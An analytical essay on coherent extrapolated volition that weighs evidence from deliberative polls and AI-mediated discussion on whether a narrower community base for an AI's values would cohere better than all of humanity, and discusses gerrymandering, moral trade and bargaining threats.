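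His claim is compatible with the tiny changes in the 21 polls, because the gap between two parties can shrink a lot without changing overall agreement much. Suppose two equally large parties average 0.4 and 0.6 on an issue, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each. Halving the gap between them lowers the overall standard deviation only from 0.269 to 0.255. Similarly, even if growing up together closed half the gap between Icelanders and everyone else, most of humanity's disagreement would remain, because most of it lies within countries.

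### Agreeing on what the question is

Discussion seems to do better at the more modest task of getting people to see a question in the same terms. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion brings people's rankings closer to a common order, the single-peaked pattern that rules out majority cycles. They used nine deliberative polls, covering 13 issues, in which participants had ranked three or more options.

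Energy policy is an example. People who know little about it may rank coal, gas and wind in any order. As they learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between, they can place all three on a line from cheapest to cleanest. They may still prefer different sources, but hardly anyone will rank gas last.

For each issue, List and colleagues found the ordering of the options that fitted the most participants and measured the proportion it fitted. This proportion, which reflects how far people agreed about what was in dispute, rose by an average of 0.101 during the polls. Agreement about the best option, in effect the chance that two participants had the same favourite, rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by 0.046 on average.

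Learning appears to have played a part. Factual knowledge rose by the equivalent of 22 points on a 100-point exam. Among participants who finished with above-average knowledge, the proportion who fitted the common order rose by 0.147, compared with 0.052 among the rest. Some of the increase could have come from copying politicians' opinions or reading the news before the event. To separate these from the discussion itself, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues ran a randomised experiment inside the poll in New Haven, Connecticut, reported in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*. Half the participants discussed the local airport before tax sharing between towns, and the other half did the reverse. List and colleagues regard the results as reassurance that the discussion mattered.

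The gains were confined to questions people had not already argued about. On the British monarchy, the Australian republic and New Haven's airport, all of which had been in the news, the proportion hardly changed on average (−0.006). Among the less knowledgeable participants it fell by 0.106. Nine of the 13 issues were about electricity in Texas, on which few people had fixed opinions. In this respect, religion and sexuality, which divide countries most, are far more like the monarchy than like electricity. Extrapolated people would have thought about everything at length, so they might already have whatever common ordering discussion can provide and still disagree.

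Even the successes came from people who shared a language and a government. Fred and Greta would first have to find a dimension that makes sense in both of their lives, which nobody in these nine polls had to do.

### Discussion across borders

Europolis, a deliberative poll held in Brussels in 2009, brought together about 350 citizens of the 27 countries then in the European Union to discuss immigration and climate change through interpreters. Luskin and colleagues analysed 21 deliberative polls, including two that covered the European Union, and found only trivial differences between the results in English-speaking democracies and those elsewhere. Translation and mixed nationalities do not seem to prevent people from having the same kind of discussion.

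The usual measures don't show whether Poles and Spaniards ended up closer. They track variation within each small group, and a group containing both could become slightly more united because of changes among its Poles alone. Testing the claim about communities requires measuring both the gap between national averages and the disagreement among people of the same nationality, before and after discussion.

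Meta has worked with Stanford University on much larger forums, including one in 2022 on bullying in virtual reality that involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. Forums of this size could measure differences between countries precisely. But most people can argue comfortably in only one language, and in a forum grouped by language, people talk mainly with others from their own country. The forum then resembles extrapolating many communities separately, with the same briefing for each.

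### Discussion through an AI

An AI can pass arguments between people who never meet. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a study of a system they called the Habermas Machine. People in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted a statement for the whole group. The members criticised the draft and the model revised it. More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. Participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided at the end.

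This is closer to CEV than a weekend of discussion in a hotel, because a machine looks for what a group could jointly support. However, the researchers had trained the model to write statements that people would endorse, and people may endorse a statement because it leaves out whatever they disagree about. Fred and Greta could both endorse a statement that education matters, but an AI couldn't work out from it what to put in a school. The drop in division is better evidence because people reported their own opinions again afterwards, but it came from a short exchange among residents of one country.

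Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) study discussions of climate action in like-minded groups, where a generative AI creates characters from public opinion surveys and has them make evidence-based arguments for the missing side. This design addresses one suspected cause of the Colorado result, the one-sided supply of arguments. An AI might use a similar method to extrapolate Icelanders' volitions without isolating them from the views of people elsewhere.

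An argument from an invented character may affect people less than meeting a real person does. In the Finnish experiment, opponents of immigration who had an immigrant in their group became about 0.8 points more favourable than other opponents, even after allowing for whether the group was mixed. Only 28 opponents had an immigrant in their group, so the figure is uncertain.

### Reflection or conformity

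People's views may converge because they have heard a good argument, or because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Hassan calls the second kind of convergence arational in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, meaning that reasons did not bring it about. He is answering Michael Smith, who expects all fully rational people to share some desires. As evidence, Smith says that historical arguments about slavery, women's rights and democracy have tended to end in agreement, and that the best explanation is that people discovered moral truths.

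Hassan grants the history but asks why people came to agree. For Smith's argument to work, people on the losing side must have met a sound argument, recognised it as sound, and changed their minds for that reason. But people can come to agree for other reasons. A skilled or attractive speaker may persuade them with a poor argument. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room gave very different estimates of how far a spot of light seemed to move, but their estimates grew more alike when they had to give them in front of each other. A minority may also lack the standing to be believed, or may have lost the institutions that kept its ideas alive.

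People may even want agreement for its own sake. A football team, for example, needs its players to wear the same colour of shirt but doesn't much care which colour. Power can also produce agreement. Muslim states taxed many of their non-Muslim subjects separately, which gave them a reason to convert, and Danish nobles in the 10th century had political and financial reasons to become Christian. Hassan adds that later generations may come to sincerely hold a norm their ancestors accepted under pressure.

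He argues that agreement alone can't show that people reasoned their way to it, but he doesn't claim that these causes explain most moral agreement. Agreement in experiments calls for the same caution, although researchers there can at least check for signs of conformity.

*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) found that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike after discussion among people in Colorado. The participants were therefore not just saying what their neighbours wanted to hear. They may still have been trusting their neighbours' confidence, or responding honestly to a one-sided set of arguments.

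Agreement reached through discussion may not last once people are alone again. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a 2026 preprint, reports a laboratory experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion moved their choices towards a fair division in both like-minded and mixed groups. Selfish people in mixed groups gave up the most, and generous people kept slightly more than before. These effects disappeared when participants went back to deciding alone. An AI would therefore find agreement on how much to give only if it extrapolated the participants together rather than separately. The Finnish results lasted longer, as opinions held steady or kept changing in the same direction for three weeks.

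A third possibility is to track each person's views. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Polarization* that two very different processes can leave a group with the same distribution of opinions. Here are four people's views on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Before | If everyone moves halfway to the average | If people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Björn | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
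| Katrín | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Jón | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Both outcomes contain the same four numbers, so any measure of agreement gives the same result for both. In the middle column, everyone has compromised in proportion and the order is unchanged, which is what conformity would tend to produce. In the last column, Anna has become more favourable than Jón, which suggests that each of them reconsidered. The test isn't conclusive, because people who answer carelessly also change places, and a good argument might move everybody a little in the same direction without changing their order.

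In Finland, learning facts did not seem to explain why opinions changed. The proportion of questions about immigration that people answered correctly rose from 43% to 63%, by about the same amount in like-minded and mixed groups, but how much a person learned did not predict how much their opinion changed. Opinions changed more among people who thought that those who disagreed with them might have good reasons, and among opponents of immigration who had talked to supporters. These opponents may have heard moral arguments that a factual quiz doesn't test, or they may have found it harder to speak against immigrants in front of people who liked them. The second explanation can't account for the opponents who talked only to other opponents and still became less opposed.

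### What this means for growing up together

If a few hours with other people can change what someone says they want, decades together could change it far more. Growing up farther together would include everything on Hassan's list as well as the good arguments. The other clauses in the definition of CEV would remove some of what is on that list. People who knew more and thought better would be harder to fool with rhetoric, and someone who wished to be braver would be less afraid of being the only one to disagree.

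The wish to get along is different, because people may approve of it in themselves. Fred might accept Greta's rule about hiring because he would rather live under one rule with her than under two. Nobody has tricked him, and he might still be glad of the choice years later. Yudkowsky's proposal could count his acceptance as part of his volition, although he was not convinced by Greta's rule and would have accepted several others. If they would have settled on Fred's rule from a different starting point, the AI should leave the question open, as with the two constitutions.

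These doubts apply at least as strongly to existing communities. Icelanders' values have been shaped for more than a thousand years by persuasion, royal power and fear of gossip, as well as by honest argument. Around the year 1000, their assembly adopted Christianity for the whole country, largely to avoid a civil war between Christians and pagans. Their descendants were sincere Christians for centuries. An AI that started from modern Icelanders would inherit the results of such settlements as shared values, and could not easily distinguish them from values Icelanders had reached by reasoning.

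Luskin and colleagues tested for assimilation in deliberative polls by checking whether groups moved towards the initial opinions of men, the better educated and the better off. On average, the groups moved very slightly the other way or hardly at all, and members of the two sides moved towards each other. Careful rules can evidently stop socially advantaged participants from pulling everyone else towards their opinions, at least over a weekend and among people who already have equal votes.

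### From hours to decades

The Finnish participants talked for about three and a quarter hours. Fifty years of waking life, at 16 hours a day, is 292,000 hours, or about 90,000 times as long. Luskin and colleagues think a few days of discussion could hardly undo the effects of a lifetime.

The length of a discussion matters because its early effects may differ from its later ones. Correcting a false belief about welfare payments takes minutes, and most people would correct it the same way. After that, people would have to decide what they owe to strangers, and each answer would affect how they judged the next argument. Opinions could converge for a week, then diverge over the next forty years. Or the first days could produce only defensiveness, which would fade once people became friends. Short experiments can show whether information and contact with other people initially push opinions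 in a given direction. They can also show that agreement depends on who takes part, which an AI would have to consider however long its extrapolation ran.

Existing studies have a gap that researchers could fill now. Colorado compared two like-minded groups, Finland compared like-minded with mixed groups in one region, and most deliberative polls sampled one country. A direct test would recruit random samples from several communities and from the world as a whole, and assign people by lot to one of four conditions:

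- a group of eight people from the same community, whatever their opinions
- a group with four people from each of two communities
- a group of eight people from anywhere in the world
- the same information, with nobody to discuss it with

Everyone would get the same briefing and the same number of hours. All the groups should also use interpreters, even where members share a language. Otherwise the same-community groups would get through more conversation in the time, and the advantage from speed would look like an effect of shared values.

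Participants would answer in private before the event, at the end and a year later. The questions should include some that divide countries, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and some that few people have considered. The researchers would compare people from different groups, because eight Icelanders who talk for days may become unanimous by following whoever spoke first. If ten groups of Icelanders unanimously chose one answer and ten others unanimously chose the opposite, two Icelanders from different groups would agree only about half the time. Similar answers from separate groups would be much better evidence of something that Icelanders share.

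The experiment would have to be large. If 10% of the variance on a question lies between societies, variance within a community is on average 10% lower than in humanity. With bell-shaped answers, an estimate of variance from *n* independent people is typically off by a fraction of about

√(2 / *n*)

That is 9% with 240 people, nearly as large as the difference to be measured, and about 3% with 2,000. People in the same group also influence each other, so the researchers would need more people in each condition than this formula gives. Meta's 2022 forum was large enough to suggest that such numbers are achievable.

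The three views of extrapolated disagreement predict different results. If humanity's extrapolated volitions would largely agree, people in the worldwide groups should become almost as united as people who talk only to compatriots, and the gaps between communities should shrink. If volitions would agree more within communities, compatriots should remain closer to one another than to foreigners even after talking to foreigners, and their views should change in similar ways when they learn the same facts. If disagreement would persist in groups of any size, differences within communities should remain large in every condition, whether or not the gaps between communities change.

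The people who only read the briefing would provide the comparison for Arbital's version of CEV, and the groups that talked would provide the comparison for the 2004 version. If compatriots agreed more only after talking to each other, their greater agreement would depend on keeping them together.

Researchers could also vary how long groups meet, with some meeting for one day, some for a week and some every month for several years. Even the longest meetings would involve far less reflection than extrapolating a volition, but the comparison would show whether agreement keeps rising, levels off or begins to fall. A rise followed by a fall would fit Armstrong's prediction that people diverge as extrapolation goes further.

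## Whether greater agreement justifies a narrower base

If an experiment like this one, or an extrapolation itself, showed that Icelanders' volitions cohere much more than humanity's, programmers would know that a base of Icelanders gives an AI clearer instructions. They would still have to decide whether that justifies leaving everyone else out.

### Asking a different question

Yudkowsky designed CEV to find out what humanity wants. If the extrapolation finds no agreement, he thinks programmers can't fix this by having the AI compute something else that has an answer. He calls that "fighting alligators instead of draining the swamp". Extrapolating only Icelanders might produce more agreement, but it would show only what Icelanders want, and the disagreement among everyone else would remain.

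Someone could avoid this objection by saying openly that the AI should serve Icelanders. But then agreement can't be the whole reason for choosing them, since a single person would agree with themselves even more. Coherence makes a base easier to act on, so it can help programmers choose between two bases that are acceptable for other reasons.

Agreement can also make an outcome worse. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a 51% majority that agrees about everything and would mildly like an AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that always chose the option that beats every other option in a one-to-one vote would hurt them. Under CEV, the minority's strong opposition would count against the plan, but it would not count if programmers extrapolated only the majority.

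If humanity wants nothing coherent, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. He also forbids programmers to force an answer out of a method that the AI has found inadequate. A safe failure leaves people no worse off and shows the programmers that something is wrong. Switching to a narrower base might hide the problem, since the same mistake made about every Icelander can look like agreement.

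The Arbital entry treats a complete failure as more suspect. If the AI reported that people don't coherently want to avoid being turned into paperclips, the most likely explanation would be that the programmers had defined volition badly. They should then reconsider the definition rather than remove people from the base.

### Another try or gerrymandering

Yudkowsky does let programmers try more than one plausible definition of "want" in search of coherence, though he calls this dangerous. He sets five conditions:

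- The search looks for coherence and nothing else.
- It covers only a few possibilities.
- It settles for a good enough result instead of looking for the best one.
- The procedure doesn't force agreement where none exists.
- A Last Judge looks at the answer and checks that it makes sense.

The conditions apply to procedures that could plausibly determine what humanity wants. Extrapolating only Icelanders no longer does that, so the conditions don't cover a programmer who tries humanity first and Iceland second, even if he could claim to meet the first three. Extrapolating farther, or evaluating the steps in another order, changes the AI's account of what Greta wants, whereas moving to an Icelandic base leaves her out. If she was one of the people who disagreed, removing her also comes close to forcing agreement.

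The second condition would be hard to meet if the programmer had no reason to choose Iceland in particular. A search for the most coherent community might cover hundreds of candidates, and some would look united by chance. Suppose two members of any community would really agree 70% of the time, but the AI's estimate for each community is typically off by 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate would be as follows.

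| Bases tried | Choice in bits | Average score of the apparent winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 16 | 4 | 79% |
| 200 | 7.6 | 84% |

One bit is the amount of choice in a yes-or-no decision between equal options. Yudkowsky's limit of three tries amounts to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and he is extremely reluctant to allow sixteen. The Arbital entry adds that after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. In the table, the winner of 200 candidates seems far more united than humanity, even though no community really agrees more than any other.

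If the first result were rejected, Yudkowsky would consider only imaginary substitute bases, such as an idealised generic human, so none of them would give an existing group control over everyone else.

The Arbital entry has a more detailed plan for narrowing the base in case most people remain selfish after extrapolation. The AI first extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and asks them only whether the result for everyone is too horrible to allow. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but removes whatever parts of people's extrapolated decision-making would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject this result too, the AI shuts down safely.

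This plan narrows the base because of a terrible outcome, whereas a community base would narrow it because of a lack of agreement. The plan also removes people's disregard for others wherever they live. An Icelander who would happily ignore all foreigners would lose that part of his influence under the plan but keep it in an Icelandic base. He would have little reason to complain about the loss, since he would have treated others the same way. A kind Nigerian left out of an Icelandic base would have good reason to complain.

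### Advice for hostile programmers

The al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment looked for advice that an enemy would accept. Yudkowsky asks his readers to do the same when he discusses Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. Readers may advise Yudkowsky on whom an AI should serve, but he will delete their own names from the advice. Carol can't recommend herself and doesn't want to recommend Dennis, so her best option is to recommend a rule that ignores claims like Dennis's.

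The rule "extrapolate your own community" would pass this test because it names no particular group. But the al-Qaeda programmers could follow it by extrapolating people who share their faith and politics, and few Icelanders would want that. The rule "extrapolate whichever community agrees most" has a similar problem, because that community might be a sect.

A supporter of extrapolating only Nobel laureates accepts that al-Qaeda should extrapolate all of humanity but denies that everyone else must do the same. He judges the laureates to be a better choice than humanity and al-Qaeda's candidates a worse one. His position is consistent, and he may be right about both groups. However, the al-Qaeda programmers would be just as confident in their own judgement, so his reply gives them no reason to change their plan.

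He also objects that programmers are not behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device for asking what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. One answer is that programmers don't have to imagine ignorance, because they already don't know which of their moral beliefs are wrong. White programmers in Virginia in 1800 might have considered white Virginians an obviously sensible base, which would have excluded the enslaved people who were best placed to correct them.

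Yudkowsky says that programmers who use their own standard of wisdom to decide whose volitions count are taking over the world by proxy. If even the wisest people might not be good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them farther, and he sees no reason not to do the same for everyone.

### A reason to fight

Yudkowsky also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting conditions. Imagine ten communities of equal power. Each values an AI based on its own members at 100, one based on all humanity at 60 and one based on some other community at 20. If they fought and each had an equal chance of winning, the average result for each would be

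0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28

All ten would do better with the species-wide AI, even before counting the damage from the fight. A community would need more than a 50% chance of winning to prefer fighting.

That advantage depends on how useful the species-wide AI would be. Suppose humanity agrees on so little that each community values that AI at only 30. A community would then be tempted to fight if it had more than a 12.5% chance of winning. Weak agreement across humanity therefore makes peace harder to keep, but it does not give any of the ten communities a claim that the other nine would accept.

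One reader of the Arbital entry doubts that giving all living humans equal weight would prevent a fight. Rich people might want influence to follow wealth, and people with many children might want future generations to count. Equal weight would also take much of the influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator. The reader suggests giving each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break away. That might prevent conflict among powerful people, but Fred's people, who couldn't threaten the project, would get almost no influence.

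Arbital leaves out animals because extrapolated humans could add them later and because animals' extrapolated volitions might contain something dreadful. The entry concedes that the same two reasons would let the project's contributors extrapolate only themselves. Its argument for including other humans is instead that they, unlike animals, can support a project, permit it or become angry about it. By that standard, a community base might be acceptable if the people it left out agreed to it. Foreigners might agree to an AI that extrapolated only Icelanders if it managed only Iceland's affairs, but they would not have that reason to accept one that controlled the world.

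### A division that nobody could undo

Yudkowsky objects that if individuals were extrapolated separately, nobody could later correct the rules between them. The same objection applies to communities. A species-wide process could decide to divide itself, for example by giving each community its own AI, but separate AIs would have no shared authority that could merge them. If merging were possible and dividing were not, Yudkowsky would start with individuals.

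A commenter raised this objection to the "Archipelago" proposal in the discussion of *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*. The commenter who had proposed it replied that the objection applies to any design, because avoiding the problem would require programmers to know in advance what people really want and how they would react to getting it, which nobody can.

Every design begins with guesses, but some are easier to correct than others. Suppose the programmers put Greta in an AI's "Hamburg" group when she would rather belong to a wider European one. In a species-wide process, people could agree to redraw the groups, but with separate processes this might need the consent of every AI involved, including one whose community would lose members. The commenter's longer version, Constrained Universal Altruism, lets the extrapolated mind of a large human group interpret the rules, but the constraints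 are permanent.

An AI that extrapolated only Icelanders would be easier to change than a set of islands, because the extrapolated Icelanders could decide to include everyone. But outsiders would have no say in that decision and would depend on the Icelanders' goodwill.

A species-wide process can also take irreversible steps, such as permanently excluding a minority. Yudkowsky guesses that whatever replaces the initial procedure will contain a bill of rights that might bind every later system forever. Starting with everyone therefore leaves more options open at first, but doesn't ensure that they stay open.

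### The cost of too little agreement

Supporters of a narrower base can reply that fairness at the start matters much less than the result. If a select group's volitions would make billions of lives better, they think excluding people from the initial process is a minor harm by comparison, especially if the group might later include everyone. This is a serious argument if the group would produce a better future for outsiders. Greater agreement within the group doesn't show that it would, because Icelanders could agree strongly on a future that suits only Iceland.

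They also worry that the project could fail in practice. If programmers had to study every living person before switching the AI on, they would need cooperation from people who wanted nothing to do with it. If the extrapolation then shut down without a result, a second attempt might get much less support. A failed attempt with a few thousand volunteers would cause far less disruption.

But programmers could draw an equally small group by lottery from the whole world. Suppose 80% of humanity and 95% of Icelanders would favour some wish. If the AI estimated humanity's support from a random sample of 1,000 people worldwide, it would typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points. An estimate based only on Icelanders would be about 15 points too high, however many the AI studied. One critic of the laureate proposal adds that if studying a particular subset were the best shortcut to humanity's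 volition, a competent AI could work that out.

Yudkowsky thinks even very rough models of today's people, based on little information, might predict some of humanity's wishes. He guesses that people would want a limited set of emergency measures to give civilisation time to grow up, and would not want an AI to decide their future. Such measures need less detailed predictions and less agreement than a plan for an ideal society.

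The Arbital entry compares helping humanity to fetching juice for two people when you can carry only one kind. You bring one that both like, if there is one, and make sure it isn't poisonous. If they have no favourite in common, you might look for a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind, then toss a coin to decide whose preference wins. Being unable to please both perfectly doesn't justify bringing nothing, and it justifies ignoring one person's wishes even less.

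An AI that provides only emergency help may still do too little. A critic of a species-wide CEV points out that the AI would have to prevent any rival from becoming as powerful as itself. If it did almost nothing else, it could block other AIs from doing good while doing little good itself. This objection is strongest after the immediate danger has passed, when people might have used a more ambitious AI to cure diseases or explore space. But by then they would also have more time to make another plan together.

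Shutting down could be worse than doing little, because someone else might then build an AI that kills everyone. Yudkowsky writes that after three failed tries, it might be better to continue despite complaints of gerrymandering than to let humanity perish. A narrow base is therefore most likely to be justified as an emergency choice after a species-wide attempt has failed. However, preventing extinction is probably among the things humanity would agree on most, so a narrow base may add little agreement in that emergency.

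### Trade instead of agreement

People can also act together without wanting the same things. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of moral trade in which Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return, both think the world has improved, although neither has changed their mind about what matters.

Much larger bargains might be possible in space. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisable society, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share resources. For example, people who care most about bliss and people who care most about wisdom could build one society that is both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect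 advanced AI to make such deals easier by finding terms that suit both sides and enforcing contracts.

Trade weakens the case for choosing a base whose members are alike. Annie and Bob might both care most about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Claudia may have more to trade with either of them than they have with each other. Two Icelanders who love the same river could find it harder to reach a deal than an Icelander and a stranger who wants land in another country.

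Deals also depend on what each side can offer and on what happens if talks fail. Fred's people might own little that anyone wants, and a majority could ban something precious to them without caring much about the ban. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that concentrated power means fewer views are represented in a bargain. An AI that served only one community could still trade with outsiders, but the community would decide how much to offer them.

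One commenter on *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* expects extrapolated people to compromise instead of trying to conquer each other, because cooperation has tended to grow over history. Another replies that CEV is a procedure and won't automatically continue a historical trend. The programmers would still have to decide how the extrapolated people may bargain.

That decision is dangerous because people can gain from making threats. Bob might care deeply about animals while Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Even if he does and she harms no animals, he would have been better off without her. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, but they think even a small risk that people will carry them out could destroy much of the value that trade creates.

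The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a model for bargaining in which delegates for different moral theories negotiate in a parliament. In his original version, if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* proposes to forbid blackmail among the delegates but concedes that nobody has fully specified how.

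Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in the lottery when it is applied to people, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Score that hell at −100, an empty future at 0 and heaven at 1. Even if everybody else would choose heaven for all, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary person. That is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary people would give up every resource they had to avoid it, and the 1% could take the entire future without harming anyone. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Bob hates all humans and wants to see as many of them hurt as possible, so he would see nothing wrong with a rule that favoured people who want to hurt others.

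Yudkowsky agrees that a negotiation should not start from such a lottery. A community base wouldn't solve the problem, because the danger depends on the proportion of such people, and 1% of Icelanders could make the same demand of the other 99%. Giving each community its own AI could add threats between communities to the threats within them. If one AI could make life unbearable for its neighbours while giving up little, its community might get whatever it wanted, however united the neighbours were.
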